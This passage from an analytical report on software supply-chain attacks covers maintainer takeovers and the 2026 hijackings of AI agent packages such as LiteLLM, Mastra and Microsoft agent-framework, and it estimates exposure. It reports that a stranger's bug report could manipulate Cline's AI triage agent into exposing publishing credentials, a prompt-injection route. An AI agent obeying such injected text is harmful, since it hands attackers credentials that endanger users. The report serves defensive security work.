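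Steiner examined the code closely and found that it would have let someone run database commands through a search, a common flaw called SQL injection. F-Droid never merged it. Steiner wondered at the time whether it was an attack or whether he was "just paranoid". After the xz disclosure in 2024, he said publicly that the pressure from new accounts, and the fact that the contributor had deleted their account, made him think it could have been deliberate.

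The evidence that this was an attack is weak. Newcomers often make this mistake, and a developer with a full-time job may well lose patience after months of requests for changes. A former F-Droid contributor who reread the discussion disputed that the supporters were false accounts, writing that one was a long-standing member of the project and another had many contributions elsewhere. No published evidence settles the question. Either way, F-Droid was right to refuse the code.

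In the better-auth case, by contrast, the code was plainly malicious, but the contributor may have been innocent. better-auth is a JavaScript library that handles logins. Its creator, Bereket Engida, noticed that one contributor's pull requests repeatedly included malicious code alongside features that people had asked for. Brandel (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Supply Chain Attack*, reports that Engida stopped these attempts and traces them to the contributor's compromised machine. A search for a distinctive string from the code found more than 30 other matches on GitHub, which suggests a broad campaign rather than patient work on one project.

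If Brandel is right, the attacker used a real volunteer's record instead of building one, so checking the contributor's identity would not have helped. Brandel also warns that refusing the merge might not have been enough if the project's build system ran code from strangers' pull requests.

### How the cases compare

| Case | What the outsider did | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | Offered by email to maintain it | Two months from first preparation to malicious code | Malicious code public for 52 days |
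| F-Droid, 2020 | Pressed for a merge | Months | Refused; intent disputed |
| OpenJS, 2024 | Asked by email to be a maintainer | Not published | Refused |
| polyfill.io, 2024 | Bought the domain and GitHub account | Four months or so from sale to public report | More than 100,000 sites loaded the altered code |
| Essential Plugin, 2025–26 | Bought the business | Three months from new account to backdoor, eight more until use | 31 plugins closed |
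| better-auth, reported 2026 | Sent pull requests | Not published | Stopped |

None of the six cases is a long con like xz. Event-stream is the closest, since right9ctrl made harmless changes for five days before adding the dependency. The F-Droid discussion lasted longer, but the contributor did not earn trust first. All three outsiders who gained control received it from someone entitled to give it, in what looked like a normal handover.

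We can't infer a success rate from the three successes in these six cases, because not every attempt is reported. A sale is reported only if the buyer abuses the project, and a refusal only if someone writes about it. Steiner waited nearly four years to describe F-Droid's experience, and both he and the OpenJS Foundation spoke up only after xz had drawn attention to such attempts.

No agent framework is on record as having faced an approach of this kind. This is only mildly reassuring, because refused approaches seldom become public, and the OpenJS alert does not name the three projects it covers. There has also been little time for such an attempt to come to light. An operation that began in the summer of 2024 and lasted as long as the one against xz would not end until December 2026.

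### The warning signs, and who else shows them

Ginn and Arasaratnam list these signs of an attempted takeover:

- A little-known person pursues a maintainer, or the maintainer's foundation or company, in a friendly but aggressive and persistent way.
- A new or unknown person asks to become a maintainer.
- Other unknown people, possibly sockpuppets, endorse the request.
- A pull request contains files that a person cannot read.
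- Source code is deliberately obscure or hard to understand.
- Security problems become gradually more serious.
- The project departs from its usual way of building and releasing software.
- Someone creates false urgency, especially to shorten a review or get around a control.

They also advise maintainers to notice their feelings, because manipulators try to make them doubt themselves or feel they are not doing enough.

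The list draws heavily on xz, and it fits other cases unevenly. The F-Droid discussion had persistence, endorsements and urgency, yet the contributor may have been honest. The only clear sign Tarr had before he gave up event-stream was that a stranger asked to maintain it. A change of owner is not on the list, so the list would not have prompted anyone to look at polyfill.io or Essential Plugin when they were sold.

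The larger problem is that honest newcomers far outnumber attackers. Suppose, for illustration, that one newcomer in 1,000 is an attacker, that the attacker always shows the signs, and that 5% of honest newcomers show them too. A maintainer would suspect about 51 of every 1,000 newcomers, and 50 of them would be honest. Even with a much better list of signs, most of the people suspected would be volunteers who are eager, impatient or new to the project's customs.

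Checking for a thin online history has the same weakness. In *A few relevant quotes* (2024), a discussion on the Linux news site LWN just after the xz disclosure, one reader described their own GitHub profile as nearly empty, with mostly bug reports and comments on changes that interested them, and asked, "Does that make me a sock puppet?" A detailed record may not help much either, since Jia Tan's was mostly harmless. *Beneath the Mask* (2025), a study of whether contribution data can expose malicious personas, reports no earlier attempt to detect such behaviour automatically in other projects.

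Tarr's experience shows why maintainers accept offers from strangers. In his *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018), he wrote that he had shared publishing rights before, that this was common practice among npm developers, and that right9ctrl had looked like someone trying to help. He compared maintaining a popular package to his promotion from dishwasher to cook, a job with far more responsibility for 50 cents more an hour, except that the package came with no raise.

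Refusing would also have caused problems, because thousands of packages would have kept depending on code whose author had lost interest, with nobody ready to fix the next bug. At F-Droid, users waited longer for a better search, and the contributor left, complaining that the project fought "contributions made in good faith". If the contribution was made in good faith, F-Droid's caution kept out a flawed patch but also drove away a volunteer.

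Projects can reduce this problem by giving newcomers tasks freely but granting powers slowly. Ginn and Arasaratnam recommend requiring a second reviewer even for maintainers' own changes, limiting npm publishing rights to a few people, and periodically checking who has access and whether anyone has met them. Under those rules, a newcomer can fix bugs for years without anyone having to decide whether the newcomer is honest. But the rules need at least two active maintainers, and event-stream had none. Tarr proposed that companies pay maintainers or that users of a package help maintain it, and he preferred the second.

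## Case reports: agent framework packages hijacked in 2026

Attackers published malicious releases of several AI agent packages in 2026. Where investigators know how they did it, the attackers had either stolen access or tricked someone who already had it. No one has documented an attacker becoming a maintainer of an agent framework by slowly earning trust.

### Credentials that still worked

Cline is an open source coding agent that runs in a code editor or from the command line. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to upload a new version of the command-line tool to npm. According to Cline, the tool's code was unchanged, but installing that version also installed OpenClaw, an AI agent that can operate a user's computer. OpenClaw is a legitimate program rather than malware, but the victims hadn't asked for it. The version was available for about eight hours before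 Cline replaced it.

Eight days earlier, the security researcher Adnan Khan had published a weakness in how Cline handled bug reports. An AI agent sorted new reports automatically, and anyone could file one. Khan explained that a stranger could use a report to manipulate the agent and then reach the credentials for publishing Cline's releases. Cline shut down the automation and began replacing its credentials, but a token that could publish to npm still worked on 17 February. Cline did not identify the person who used it.

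LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that lets other software use many language model providers through one interface. Its operators usually give it an API key for each provider. Attackers hijacked LiteLLM twice in 2026 by different routes.

The March attack began in Trivy, a separate open source tool that scans software for known security holes and that many projects run automatically during their builds. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, a group called TeamPCP took over one of Trivy's service accounts on 19 March. The group published a malicious version of the scanner and altered 75 of the 76 version labels of the add-on that runs Trivy on GitHub. Rami McCarthy, a researcher at the security company Wiz, connected LiteLLM's build system to the Trivy attack and pointed investigators to the GitHub account of LiteLLM's owner.

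On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. Datadog, a monitoring company, found that both collected cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines and secrets from build systems. FutureSearch (2026), a company that reported the attack to PyPI, says one of them was uploaded at 10:52 UTC. This version also contained a startup file that ran its code whenever Python started.

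At 13:03 UTC, FutureSearch noted that the owner's account had closed a user's public bug report about the malware as "not planned" while hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the owner's accounts completely. PyPI quarantined the project, which blocked installation, and lifted the quarantine that evening after the bad versions had been withdrawn.

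Several companies say they noticed early. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* reports that the company's automated tools blocked the compromised versions within seconds of publication, but that those versions stayed on PyPI for at least two hours. Because a private scanner protects only the company's own customers, everyone else remains exposed until someone alerts the registry and it acts.

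TeamPCP moved from project to project using tokens stolen from developers who had installed infected packages, according to PyPI's (2026) incident report. The security company Trend Micro thinks the campaign did not single out AI software. In its analysis, LiteLLM was affected because it used a compromised tool, and it was valuable to the attackers because gateways like it hold so many keys.

The October attack on LiteLLM began on 27 May, when someone on the team accidentally put a settings file in a public repository, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), which quotes the team's account. The file contained the master key to a deployment of LiteLLM's Agent Platform, a system the team uses to run AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the change and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

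On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the platform and found a GitHub token there. The team had stored the token so that its agents could open pull requests, a task that needs few permissions. But it belonged to the organisation owner's account, and LiteLLM admits that it was "not scoped down". The attacker therefore had owner access to every repository. That night, the attacker also obtained the tokens of two engineers with maintainer privileges and deleted the records of the automated jobs used to get them.

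Eleven days later, the attacker needed approval to publish a release. LiteLLM normally required an authorised engineer to start a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in the company's office, to approve it. Earlier that week, the team had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and a second engineer's to approve it. The timing may have been luck, since the attacker had held both tokens since 10 October.

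The malicious version of LiteLLM reached PyPI at 11:40 UTC on 21 October, and infected container images followed within minutes. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06. PyPI quarantined the version at 13:23, but Docker Hub kept distributing the infected container images until 14:20. The attacker had altered LiteLLM's release system, so the malicious version came through the project's usual channel.

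### Two maintainers whom attackers deceived

Axios, a JavaScript library for sending requests over the web, is not an agent framework, but many AI tools install it. Its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, published an account of how attackers gained access to his computer in March 2026. Over about two weeks, someone posing as the founder of a company contacted him, invited him to the company's chat workspace and arranged an online meeting. During the meeting, he was told some of his software was out of date. He installed what he took to be the update, and it gave the attackers remote control of his computer.

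On 31 March, they used his npm account to publish two malicious versions of axios. As in the event-stream attack of 2018, the attackers added a malicious dependency without changing the library's own code. Users soon filed reports, but the attackers used his GitHub account to delete them. Another maintainer noticed but could not remove the hijacked account because it had higher permissions than his own. He asked npm for help, and npm took the versions down about three hours after the first upload.

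Mastra is an agent framework for JavaScript and TypeScript, published as more than 100 npm packages. Early on 17 June 2026 UTC, an attacker used one person's publishing rights to release new versions of nearly all of them. According to SafeDep's *Mastra npm scope takeover*, the framework's code was unchanged, but each package had one new dependency, a malicious copy of a popular date library that ran its code during installation.

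Microsoft (2026) noticed the attack because someone had uploaded the new version of the main package by hand, while all earlier versions had come from Mastra's automated build system on GitHub. The uploader's account used an address at an anonymous email service, and nothing in the public repository matched the change. Microsoft's monitoring recorded the package at 01:28 UTC, eight minutes after publication. Several security firms found the attack separately, and Microsoft passed its findings to npm.

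Penligent's *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack, What easy-day-js Did and How to Respond* summarises Mastra's own incident report. The maintainer received a LinkedIn message from an account that attackers had already hijacked, and clicked a suspicious link during a call. Mastra connected this to similar approaches reported by maintainers of other well-known TypeScript projects. The company required two-factor login for its publishers, but its package settings let anyone with a suitable token publish without it. Mastra removed that exception after the attack.

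Mastra's staff learned of the attack at about 03:45 UTC, two and a half hours after it began. They contacted npm and started removing the bad versions, but lost access to some of their own packages until about 05:15. By 06:57 they had removed 110 versions and marked six others as deprecated, which warns users but doesn't stop them from installing the package. npm never lets anyone reuse a version number, so Mastra also had to publish clean versions with higher numbers.

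Outside researchers disagreed with Mastra about whose account was compromised. Snyk's *A forgotten contributor account compromised the entire Mastra npm package scope* traces the compromise to the account of a former contributor whose access was never revoked. SafeDep reached the same conclusion and noted that the account had been inactive for about 16 months. Mastra's report describes the victim as a current employee.

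Mastra should know whom it employs, and the inactivity does not contradict its account. The company published through an automated system, so an employee could have worked there for years without uploading anything personally. If the outside firms were right, the remedy would be to remove people's access when they leave. That would not have helped if Mastra is right, because the problem was then a current employee with publishing rights they did not need for their daily work.

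The counts of malicious packages also differ. Mastra reports 116, published with one stolen token between 01:12 and 01:37 UTC. Wiz's *Mastra packages trojanized with malicious dependency* also gives 116, over 27 minutes. Makari, in *Over 140 popular Mastra npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack*, counted 141 between 01:15 and 02:00. SafeDep counted 143 between 01:12 and 02:36. The Hacker News' *145 Mastra npm Packages Compromised via Hijacked Contributor Account* (2026) gives a maximum of 145, based on several firms' findings.

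The lowest counts come from the shortest periods, so the attacker probably kept publishing after the burst that Mastra counted. Penligent suggests other reasons for the difference: researchers checked the registry at different times, and some counted the malicious dependency along with the Mastra packages. Mastra's 110 removals and six deprecations add up only to its own count of 116, so it is unclear which credential published the additional packages in the higher counts and who removed them.

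Users' exposure depended on whether they had installed an affected version. Likhith (2026), in *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack*, advised anyone who had installed a Mastra package that day to treat the machine as compromised. Deleting the package was not enough, because the malware copied itself elsewhere and started again at each login. It could run any command the attackers sent and listed the victim's cryptocurrency wallets, though Penligent notes that the part researchers recovered did not copy the wallets' contents. Microsoft saw the attackers return to some machines and install a second backdoor with the highest level of access to Windows.

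### Microsoft's agent-framework

Microsoft Agent Framework is Microsoft's official library for building agents. Its Python package, agent-framework, contains very little code and mainly installs the core library and a set of add-ons. At 20:35 UTC on 17 November 2026, someone uploaded a malicious version, 1.26.1, to PyPI.

*Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (SafeDep, 2026) reports that SafeDep's scanner flagged the first malicious release 22 minutes later. By 21:08 PyPI no longer offered that version, but the attacker uploaded 1.26.2 with the same malware under other file names. SafeDep flagged that one in four minutes. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) found that neither version was available by about 21:30, so each had been online for roughly half an hour or less. Removing a malicious release does not revoke the attacker's publishing rights, and here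 the attacker used them again within the hour.

Like one of the March versions of LiteLLM, both releases used a Python startup file. The malware looked mainly for credentials to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but also took tokens and keys for services such as GitHub and OpenAI. The attacker had the stolen data sent to a free public service, which recorded at most 50 deliveries, so Read, who works at Wiz, could put an unusually firm limit on the damage. Each delivery could still contain several working credentials.

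SafeDep then found a new account among the project's publishers. It had joined PyPI on the day of the attack and could publish to agent-framework and five related projects. It could not publish to agent-framework-core, which holds the framework's actual code. None of the five related projects had released anything since the account appeared. On 18 November, the day after the attack, the account still had access to all six.

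That access endangered even users who had pinned agent-framework to its last clean release. Version 1.26.0 installs four of the related projects and accepts newer versions of each, so a fresh installation would have included any malicious update to them.

The date is strong circumstantial evidence that the new account uploaded the malicious versions, but PyPI does not publish who uploads a file. As of 18 November, neither PyPI nor Microsoft had released the log that would identify the uploader, and nobody had explained how the account got its access. Only an Owner can add someone to a PyPI project, so a stolen upload token would not have been enough to add the account. If the account is the attacker's, the attacker probably controlled an Owner's account or persuaded an Owner to add it. A stolen token would be a plausible explanation for the uploads if an employee happened to add a colleague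 that day.

Read had not confirmed a cause on 17 November either. The public repository had no release matching 1.26.1 and did not contain the malicious code, which suggests that someone built the file outside Microsoft's usual process and uploaded it directly. Users had little chance of noticing this because, as SafeDep points out, even the clean release had no provenance attestation, a signed record of the source code and build system that produced it.

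In a similar incident in May, attackers used a stolen token to publish malicious versions of durabletask, another of Microsoft's Python packages. The two attacks used different malware and servers, and neither SafeDep nor Read found a link between them.

### Which cases investigators attribute to North Korea

Microsoft attributes both the axios and Mastra deceptions to a North Korean state group it calls Sapphire Sleet, which has been active since at least March 2020 and mostly steals cryptocurrency. On 19 June, two days after the Mastra attack, Microsoft expressed high confidence in that attribution, mainly because the group had used the second backdoor and the servers that delivered it in earlier operations.

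Google's security analysts had already attributed the axios attack to a group they call UNC1069. They recognised the malware as a newer version of a program the group had used before, and found some overlap with the servers from its earlier operations. Microsoft says its Sapphire Sleet group overlaps with UNC1069, so the two companies seem to be describing much the same people. Microsoft dates the axios attack to April, although the malicious versions were published and removed on 31 March UTC.

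The victims' accounts also fit Microsoft's description of Sapphire Sleet as a group that often contacts people through LinkedIn and sends fraudulent meeting links. Saayman was deceived in an online meeting, and the Mastra employee was approached on LinkedIn and clicked a link during a call. But other criminals could copy this method, since victims and security companies have described it publicly. The reused backdoor and servers are better evidence, but outsiders have to rely on the companies' records of the earlier operations.

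Amazon has also connected North Korea's Sapphire Sleet group to four supply-chain attacks on npm, according to an August report (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Amazon Links Four npm Supply-Chain Attacks to North Korea's Sapphire Sleet*). The company is concerned that generative AI is helping the group hide malware in trusted packages (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*).

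BoostSecurity and Trend Micro attribute the March attack on LiteLLM to TeamPCP because it continued the campaign that began with Trivy, while Sonatype reported only indications of a link. LiteLLM described the October attacker as unknown. SafeDep and Read named no suspect in the Microsoft case.

### How the cases compare

| Package and date | How the attacker gained access | Time online | Attributed to |
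|---|---|---|---|
| Cline's command-line tool, 17 February | Stolen publishing token that still worked after a known leak | About 8 hours | Nobody named |
| LiteLLM, 24 March | Credentials stolen through a hijacked security scanner | At least 2 hours | TeamPCP |
| axios, 31 March | Maintainer deceived over about two weeks | About 3 hours | North Korean group |
| Mastra, 17 June | Employee deceived during a call | Up to 6 hours | North Korean group |
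| LiteLLM, 21 October | Leaked key that nobody cancelled | 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI | Nobody named |
| Microsoft's agent-framework, 17 November | Unknown; new publisher account the same day | Roughly half an hour for each version | Nobody named |

In the five cases with a known route, the attackers obtained someone else's access. None of them had contributed useful work or asked to become a maintainer, so checking the background of new contributors would not have prevented any of the five attacks. Saayman's attackers deceived him in about two weeks, whereas nearly two and a half years passed between Jia Tan's first patch and the xz backdoor. Jia Tan had to persuade a project to trust a newcomer, while Saayman's attackers needed his trust only long enough to get him to install a program.

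All six attacks ended within hours, while the malicious version of event-stream was public for 52 days and the xz backdoor for 34. One reason is that these attackers wanted to collect credentials or reach many machines at once. Their code ran during installation or whenever Python started, which security companies' scanners are built to detect. Several of the malicious releases were also published outside the project's usual process. A careful insider would leave fewer of these signs, so these quick detections are weak evidence that anyone would quickly notice long-term social engineering in an agent framework.

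The speed of the response also depended on people outside the projects. Users and security companies, including Upwind, SafeDep and Microsoft, raised the alarm in the attacks on LiteLLM, axios, Mastra and agent-framework. Maintainers were sometimes poorly placed to respond because the attackers had at least as much access as they did. At LiteLLM in March and at axios, the attackers used maintainers' accounts to suppress users' warnings. Projects need a way to contact the registry without relying on an account the attacker may control, and at axios another maintainer had to make that contact.

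The projects were repeatedly slow to revoke old access. Cline had known for eight days that outsiders might have accessed its credentials. LiteLLM's staff had listed the master key for revocation about four and a half months before an attacker used it. After the malicious releases of agent-framework were gone, the suspicious account kept its publishing rights until at least the next day.

Two of the attacks went through AI agents that the projects used. Cline's agent sorted bug reports from strangers in a system from which an attacker could reach publishing credentials. LiteLLM's agents opened pull requests with a token that gave owner-level control over every repository. Neither job needed that much access. Any open source project can make this mistake, but developers of agent tools are especially likely to use agents in their own work, and both projects' agents worked close to their publishing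 systems.

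## Measurements: how exposed agent frameworks are

An hour online meant very different things for the packages that attackers hijacked in 2026. In normal use, installers download Microsoft's agent-framework about four times a minute and LiteLLM about 1,700 times. The download rate is one part of a framework's exposure, meaning how many ways there are to publish a bad release and how much harm that release could do. Outsiders can measure four things, some better than others:

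- how many accounts can publish the package
- how many machines install a new release soon after it appears
- what an installed copy can reach, such as keys, files and other services
- how many outside packages it brings along

### Figures for ten frameworks and tools

*An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) reports that GitHub has more than 100 open source agent frameworks. It identifies ten widely used ones from 1,575 agent projects and 8,710 developer discussions. The table covers seven well-known frameworks and other software that agents depend on. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. Developers add it to their programs with software development kits (SDKs), which are ordinary packages. OpenClaw, the agent that the Cline attacker installed on victims' machines, is a finished program rather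 than a library.

*ADK Arena* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks 51 Python agent frameworks by downloads. Most of the other figures come from indexes, which are websites that collect registry data: ecosyste.ms (including its *@modelcontextprotocol/sdk* and *npmjs.org namespaces* pages), PyPI Stats, DepScope, pt-edge and Socket's *langgraph* page. The OpenClaw entries come from *ASTELD* (2026) and *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026). All dates in the table are in 2026, and some entries give a version number instead of a date.

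| Tool | Accounts that can publish | Downloads or copies | Packages it declares | What a copy can reach | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain (Python) | 3 (January) | 233 million a month (June) | 3 required, 17 optional (April) | Secrets of the program using it | Snyk; Huang and colleagues; DepScope |
| LangGraph (Python) | 3 (February) | Third of 51 (June) | No figure | Secrets of the program using it | Socket; Huang and colleagues |
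| OpenAI Agents SDK | No figure | Fourth of 51 (June) | No figure | Secrets of the program using it | Huang and colleagues |
| LlamaIndex | No figure | Sixth of 51, over 1 million a month (June) | No figure | Secrets of the program using it | Huang and colleagues |
| CrewAI | No figure | 6.3 million a month (April) | 28 (April) | Secrets of the program using it | pt-edge |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | 2 (18 November) | 41,000 a week (November) | Core package: 4 required, 24 optional (April) | Azure, GitHub and model-provider credentials | SafeDep; Read; PyPI Stats |
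| Mastra | No figure; one set of credentials covered over 140 packages (June) | Over 1.1 million a week for all packages (June) | No figure | Model, cloud, database, GitHub and npm credentials | Likhith |
| MCP SDK (Python) | 10 across the project's 17 package listings (June) | 235 million a month (June) | No figure | Secrets of the program using it | ecosyste.ms |
| MCP SDK (TypeScript) | 3 (version 1.13.1) | 150 million a month (April) | No figure | Secrets of the program using it | ecosyste.ms; ecosyste.ms |
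| OpenClaw | No figure | Over 500,000 copies reachable from the internet (August) | No figure | Local tools and scripts on the user's computer | *ASTELD*; *Security of OpenClaw Agents* |

"No figure" means only that the sources in the last column do not give one. Anyone can look up a project's current publishers on its registry page, but some facts are not public for any of the ten. Registries do not disclose how many upload tokens exist for a package or who holds them, and they count downloads rather than the machines a package is installed on. Only the people running a framework can see which secrets are stored next to it.

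The indexes also make mistakes. In January, Snyk listed LangChain with no direct dependencies and at most ten contributors. By April, DepScope listed 20 dependencies. Most are optional connectors to model providers, which might explain some of the gap between the two dependency counts. Snyk's contributor count is wrong, because LangChain has far more than ten. The registry's own page is the better source for important decisions.

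### Who can publish

Three accounts could publish LangChain's Python package in January. Two could publish its JavaScript version in July, when Socket's *langchain* page showed 2.8 million downloads a week. Such small teams are typical of package registries. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of the public registry of MCP servers, cites Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that a small set of maintainers accounts for much of the risk in npm.

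A package's downloads can grow much faster than its number of maintainers. The TypeScript SDK for MCP had three publishing accounts and 16.3 million downloads a month when version 1.13.1 was current. By April 2026, its downloads were nine times higher. A newer package from the same project had six publishing accounts in August, according to DepScope's *@modelcontextprotocol/node*.

Two or three well-protected accounts with equal permissions would probably be safer than one or ten, though the best number is hard to determine. Each account is a target for theft, but the project also needs someone who can step in when one is compromised. At axios, the second maintainer lacked the permissions to do so.

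The public list also leaves out people who can publish through a project's automated build system, such as the two LiteLLM engineers whose GitHub tokens the October attacker used.

npm makes it easier to see which account published a release. According to *A Difference Without a Distinction*, it names the publishing account for every release, whereas PyPI does so only for uploads with a provenance attestation. On PyPI, outsiders usually can't tell which of the listed accounts normally publishes, so they would not notice if a different one began to.

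A count per package also doesn't show how many packages one person can reach. In May 2026, the PyPI profile page of a single personal account listed 52 projects, many of them parts of Microsoft Agent Framework. Microsoft's main package installs the core library with all its optional parts, so users get those parts without choosing them.

Commit rights are harder to count. CrewAI's repository had 922 commits by 164 people in late 2025, according to ecosyste.ms, which also scores how widely a project's commits are spread. The score is one minus the most active contributor's share of commits. CrewAI scored 0.479, so one person wrote about 52% of its commits. The JavaScript version of LangGraph had 32 committers and a score of 0.644 in May, according to ecosyste.ms' *@langchain/langgraph*, so its most active contributor wrote about 36%. These figures don't measure how many people could have merged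 code without another person's review.

### What the frameworks have in common

Huang and colleagues collected their 51 frameworks from research papers, curated lists and GitHub projects with at least 1,000 stars. They excluded finished applications and anything not written in Python, so their study does not cover Mastra or OpenClaw. For each framework, they read the files that declare its dependencies and searched its source code for other packages it loads.

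Downloads were concentrated in a few frameworks. The top five had over 93% of the total, and LangChain had more than the next four combined, so it alone accounted for at least 46%. Twenty of the 51 frameworks had fewer than 100,000 downloads a month. Few attackers would gain much from compromising those 20, but LangChain's publishing accounts would be a valuable target.

The frameworks also depend on each other. Fourteen of them use LangChain, and ten use LlamaIndex. Huang and colleagues call this a fragile concentration, but most of the links matter less for maintainer compromise than they seem to, because in 40 of 54 cases one framework's code loads another without declaring it as a dependency. In those cases, users get the second framework only if they install it separately. Only five frameworks both declare LangChain and use it.

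General-purpose packages are a bigger concern. Of the 51 frameworks, 38 require pydantic, which checks that data has the expected form; 23 require requests, which sends messages over the web; and 22 require pyyaml, which reads settings files. The people who can publish pydantic can therefore reach users of about three-quarters of the frameworks, though few of these users would think of pydantic as part of their AI system.

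Only 35.0% of the 1,223 dependency declarations in the study named one exact version, and 25.5% set no version limit. Some of the exact versions were probably in files that developers use for their own testing and that ordinary users never install from. In *LiteLLM Hack*, FutureSearch examined what users would actually receive from 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM. Of these packages, 88% would have accepted the malicious versions in March, and only 9% required one specific safe version.

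Users can install LiteLLM without choosing to, because other software depends on it. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* lists CrewAI, DSPy and OpenHands among the AI projects that do. At FutureSearch, a code editor started a plug-in that depended on LiteLLM, and the plug-in fetched the malicious version six minutes after that version was released.

Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025) mapped a larger set of packages in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*. They searched PyPI and npm for terms related to language models, then used a language model and manual checks to narrow the 54,393 packages they found to 13,486 relevant ones. A check of 270 packages found the selection 94.8% accurate. They then linked each package to its dependencies and added 180 known vulnerabilities to the map.

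About 72% of the dependency trees had fewer than five members, but the five most connected packages had an average of 1,207 dependents each. On average, a critical vulnerability affected 142 packages two steps down the dependency chain and 238 packages three steps down. The transformers library, which many developers use to run language models, affected more than 1,300 packages directly or indirectly.

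These counts overstate the effect of an ordinary bug, because a package that depends on faulty code may never run the faulty part. They are a better guide to the effect of a malicious release whose code runs during installation or when Python starts. But the map includes only links between packages related to language models, so it leaves out general-purpose packages such as pydantic, which Huang and colleagues found among the dependencies of most frameworks.

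An MCP server gives an agent a set of tools, each with a definition that describes what the tool does. *Same Name, Different Server* reports that the MCP registry does not record versions of these definitions. A user can tell an installer to keep a package at version 1.26.0, but the registry provides no equivalent way to keep a server's tools at one version.

### Estimating the damage from one incident

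The expected number of bad installs is downloads per minute, multiplied by the minutes the bad release is online and by the share of installs that take the newest version.

Microsoft's package had about 41,000 downloads a week, or 4.1 a minute. By Read's timings, users could install one of the two malicious versions for at most 55 minutes. If every install had taken the newest version, about 220 would have been malicious. SafeDep's figure of 192,000 downloads a month gives about 240. Both estimates use average download rates that include nights and weekends. The attack came on a Tuesday during the American working day, so the real rate could have been higher.

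Two organisations counted downloads of the two malicious LiteLLM versions, so their figures can be checked against each other. FutureSearch queried PyPI's download logs and found 46,996 downloads in the 46 minutes from the first upload at 10:39 UTC to 11:25, when it says PyPI quarantined the versions. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a total of more than 119,000 over 2 hours and 32 minutes.

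PyPI imposed the quarantine, so its account of the timing is the better one to use. PyPI also received the first user report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. That would be 11:58 at the earliest, more than half an hour after the quarantine time FutureSearch gives. FutureSearch's count may still be right for the first 46 minutes. If so, it covers about two-fifths of the bad downloads, and the headline figure of 47,000 is much too low.

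LiteLLM's normal download rate is less certain. Okta, a company that sells login services, says LiteLLM had 96 million downloads in the previous month. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* reports 3,408,615 in one day, which is close to Okta's daily average. PyPI gives 15 to 20 million a week as typical, or 64 to 86 million over 30 days. The table shows how the estimated share of installs that took the newest version depends on which figures are used.

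| Figures used | Downloads per minute | Minutes online | Expected downloads of all versions | Bad downloads counted | Share taking the newest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okta's rate, FutureSearch's window | 2,220 | 46 | 102,000 | 46,996 | 46% |
| Okta's rate, PyPI's window | 2,220 | 152 | 338,000 | 119,000 | 35% |
| PyPI's rate and window | 1,700 | 152 | 258,000 | 119,000 | 46% |

PyPI estimates a share of 40–50%. The first and third rows agree only because FutureSearch used both a shorter window and a smaller count, so the match adds little support. Okta roughly estimated hundreds of thousands of malicious downloads, but it assumed that the malicious versions stayed available until 16:00 UTC. PyPI's count has replaced that estimate.

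If 46% of installs also took the newest version of Microsoft's package, there would have been about 100 bad installs, but the attacker's collection service captured at most 50 deliveries. Some downloads probably came from security scanners and other systems that never ran the code, and some infected machines may have been unable to reach the service. The malware ran whenever Python started, so one machine could have sent its data more than once. There were probably fewer than 50 victims.

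The formula is more useful for comparing packages. Each additional minute that the malicious version stayed online led to about 780 bad downloads for LiteLLM and about two for Microsoft's package. LangChain has about 5,400 downloads a minute. If it had been hijacked for 55 minutes, as Microsoft's package was, and 46% of installs had taken the newest version, there would have been about 136,000 bad downloads. Microsoft's core library had 793,883 downloads a month in April, according to PyPI Stats. At that rate, a hijacking of the same length would have led to about 1,000 bad downloads even if every install took the newest version, roughly five times the estimate for the Microsoft package that was attacked.

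### What download counts miss

Most registry download figures cannot be converted into a number of machines or users. According to PyPI Stats, companies often install from a mirror, a local copy of the registry. PyPI records one download when the mirror fetches a package, however many employees then install it. For popular packages, mirrors probably make download counts understate real use. For obscure packages, the mirrors' own downloads can make up much of the total, and they increase on the day of a new release.

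Individual computers also save packages and reuse them without contacting PyPI. This lowers the download count, and it means a bad version can remain on a machine after the registry has removed it. FutureSearch advised LiteLLM users to check these saved copies. A single infected download can also end up in a container image that thousands of people use. The infected LiteLLM images on Docker Hub in October would not appear in PyPI's figures.

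Automated builds, on the other hand, inflate the download count. Many software teams build and test their code on a fresh machine after every change, and each build may download the same packages again. PyPI Stats includes these downloads because, according to the site, there is no easy way to separate them. One busy team may therefore look like hundreds of users. Build machines do not store personal files, but they often hold publishing tokens and cloud credentials, so they may be more valuable to an attacker than a laptop.

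PyPI's download logs record which program made each download, and the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* shows how to count only those made by pip. FutureSearch used this method to separate 23,142 pip downloads of LiteLLM version 1.82.8 from 8,901 made by uv, a newer installer. It then counted each pip download as a separate environment where the malware ran. That claim is too strong, because the same computer may have downloaded the package several times, and a program can download a package without installing it.

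Mastra's figure of over 1.1 million weekly downloads also overstates the number of people at risk. It adds together the downloads of all the affected packages, and installing the main framework usually installs several of them. Nobody outside npm can say how large the overstatement is.

### What an installed copy can reach

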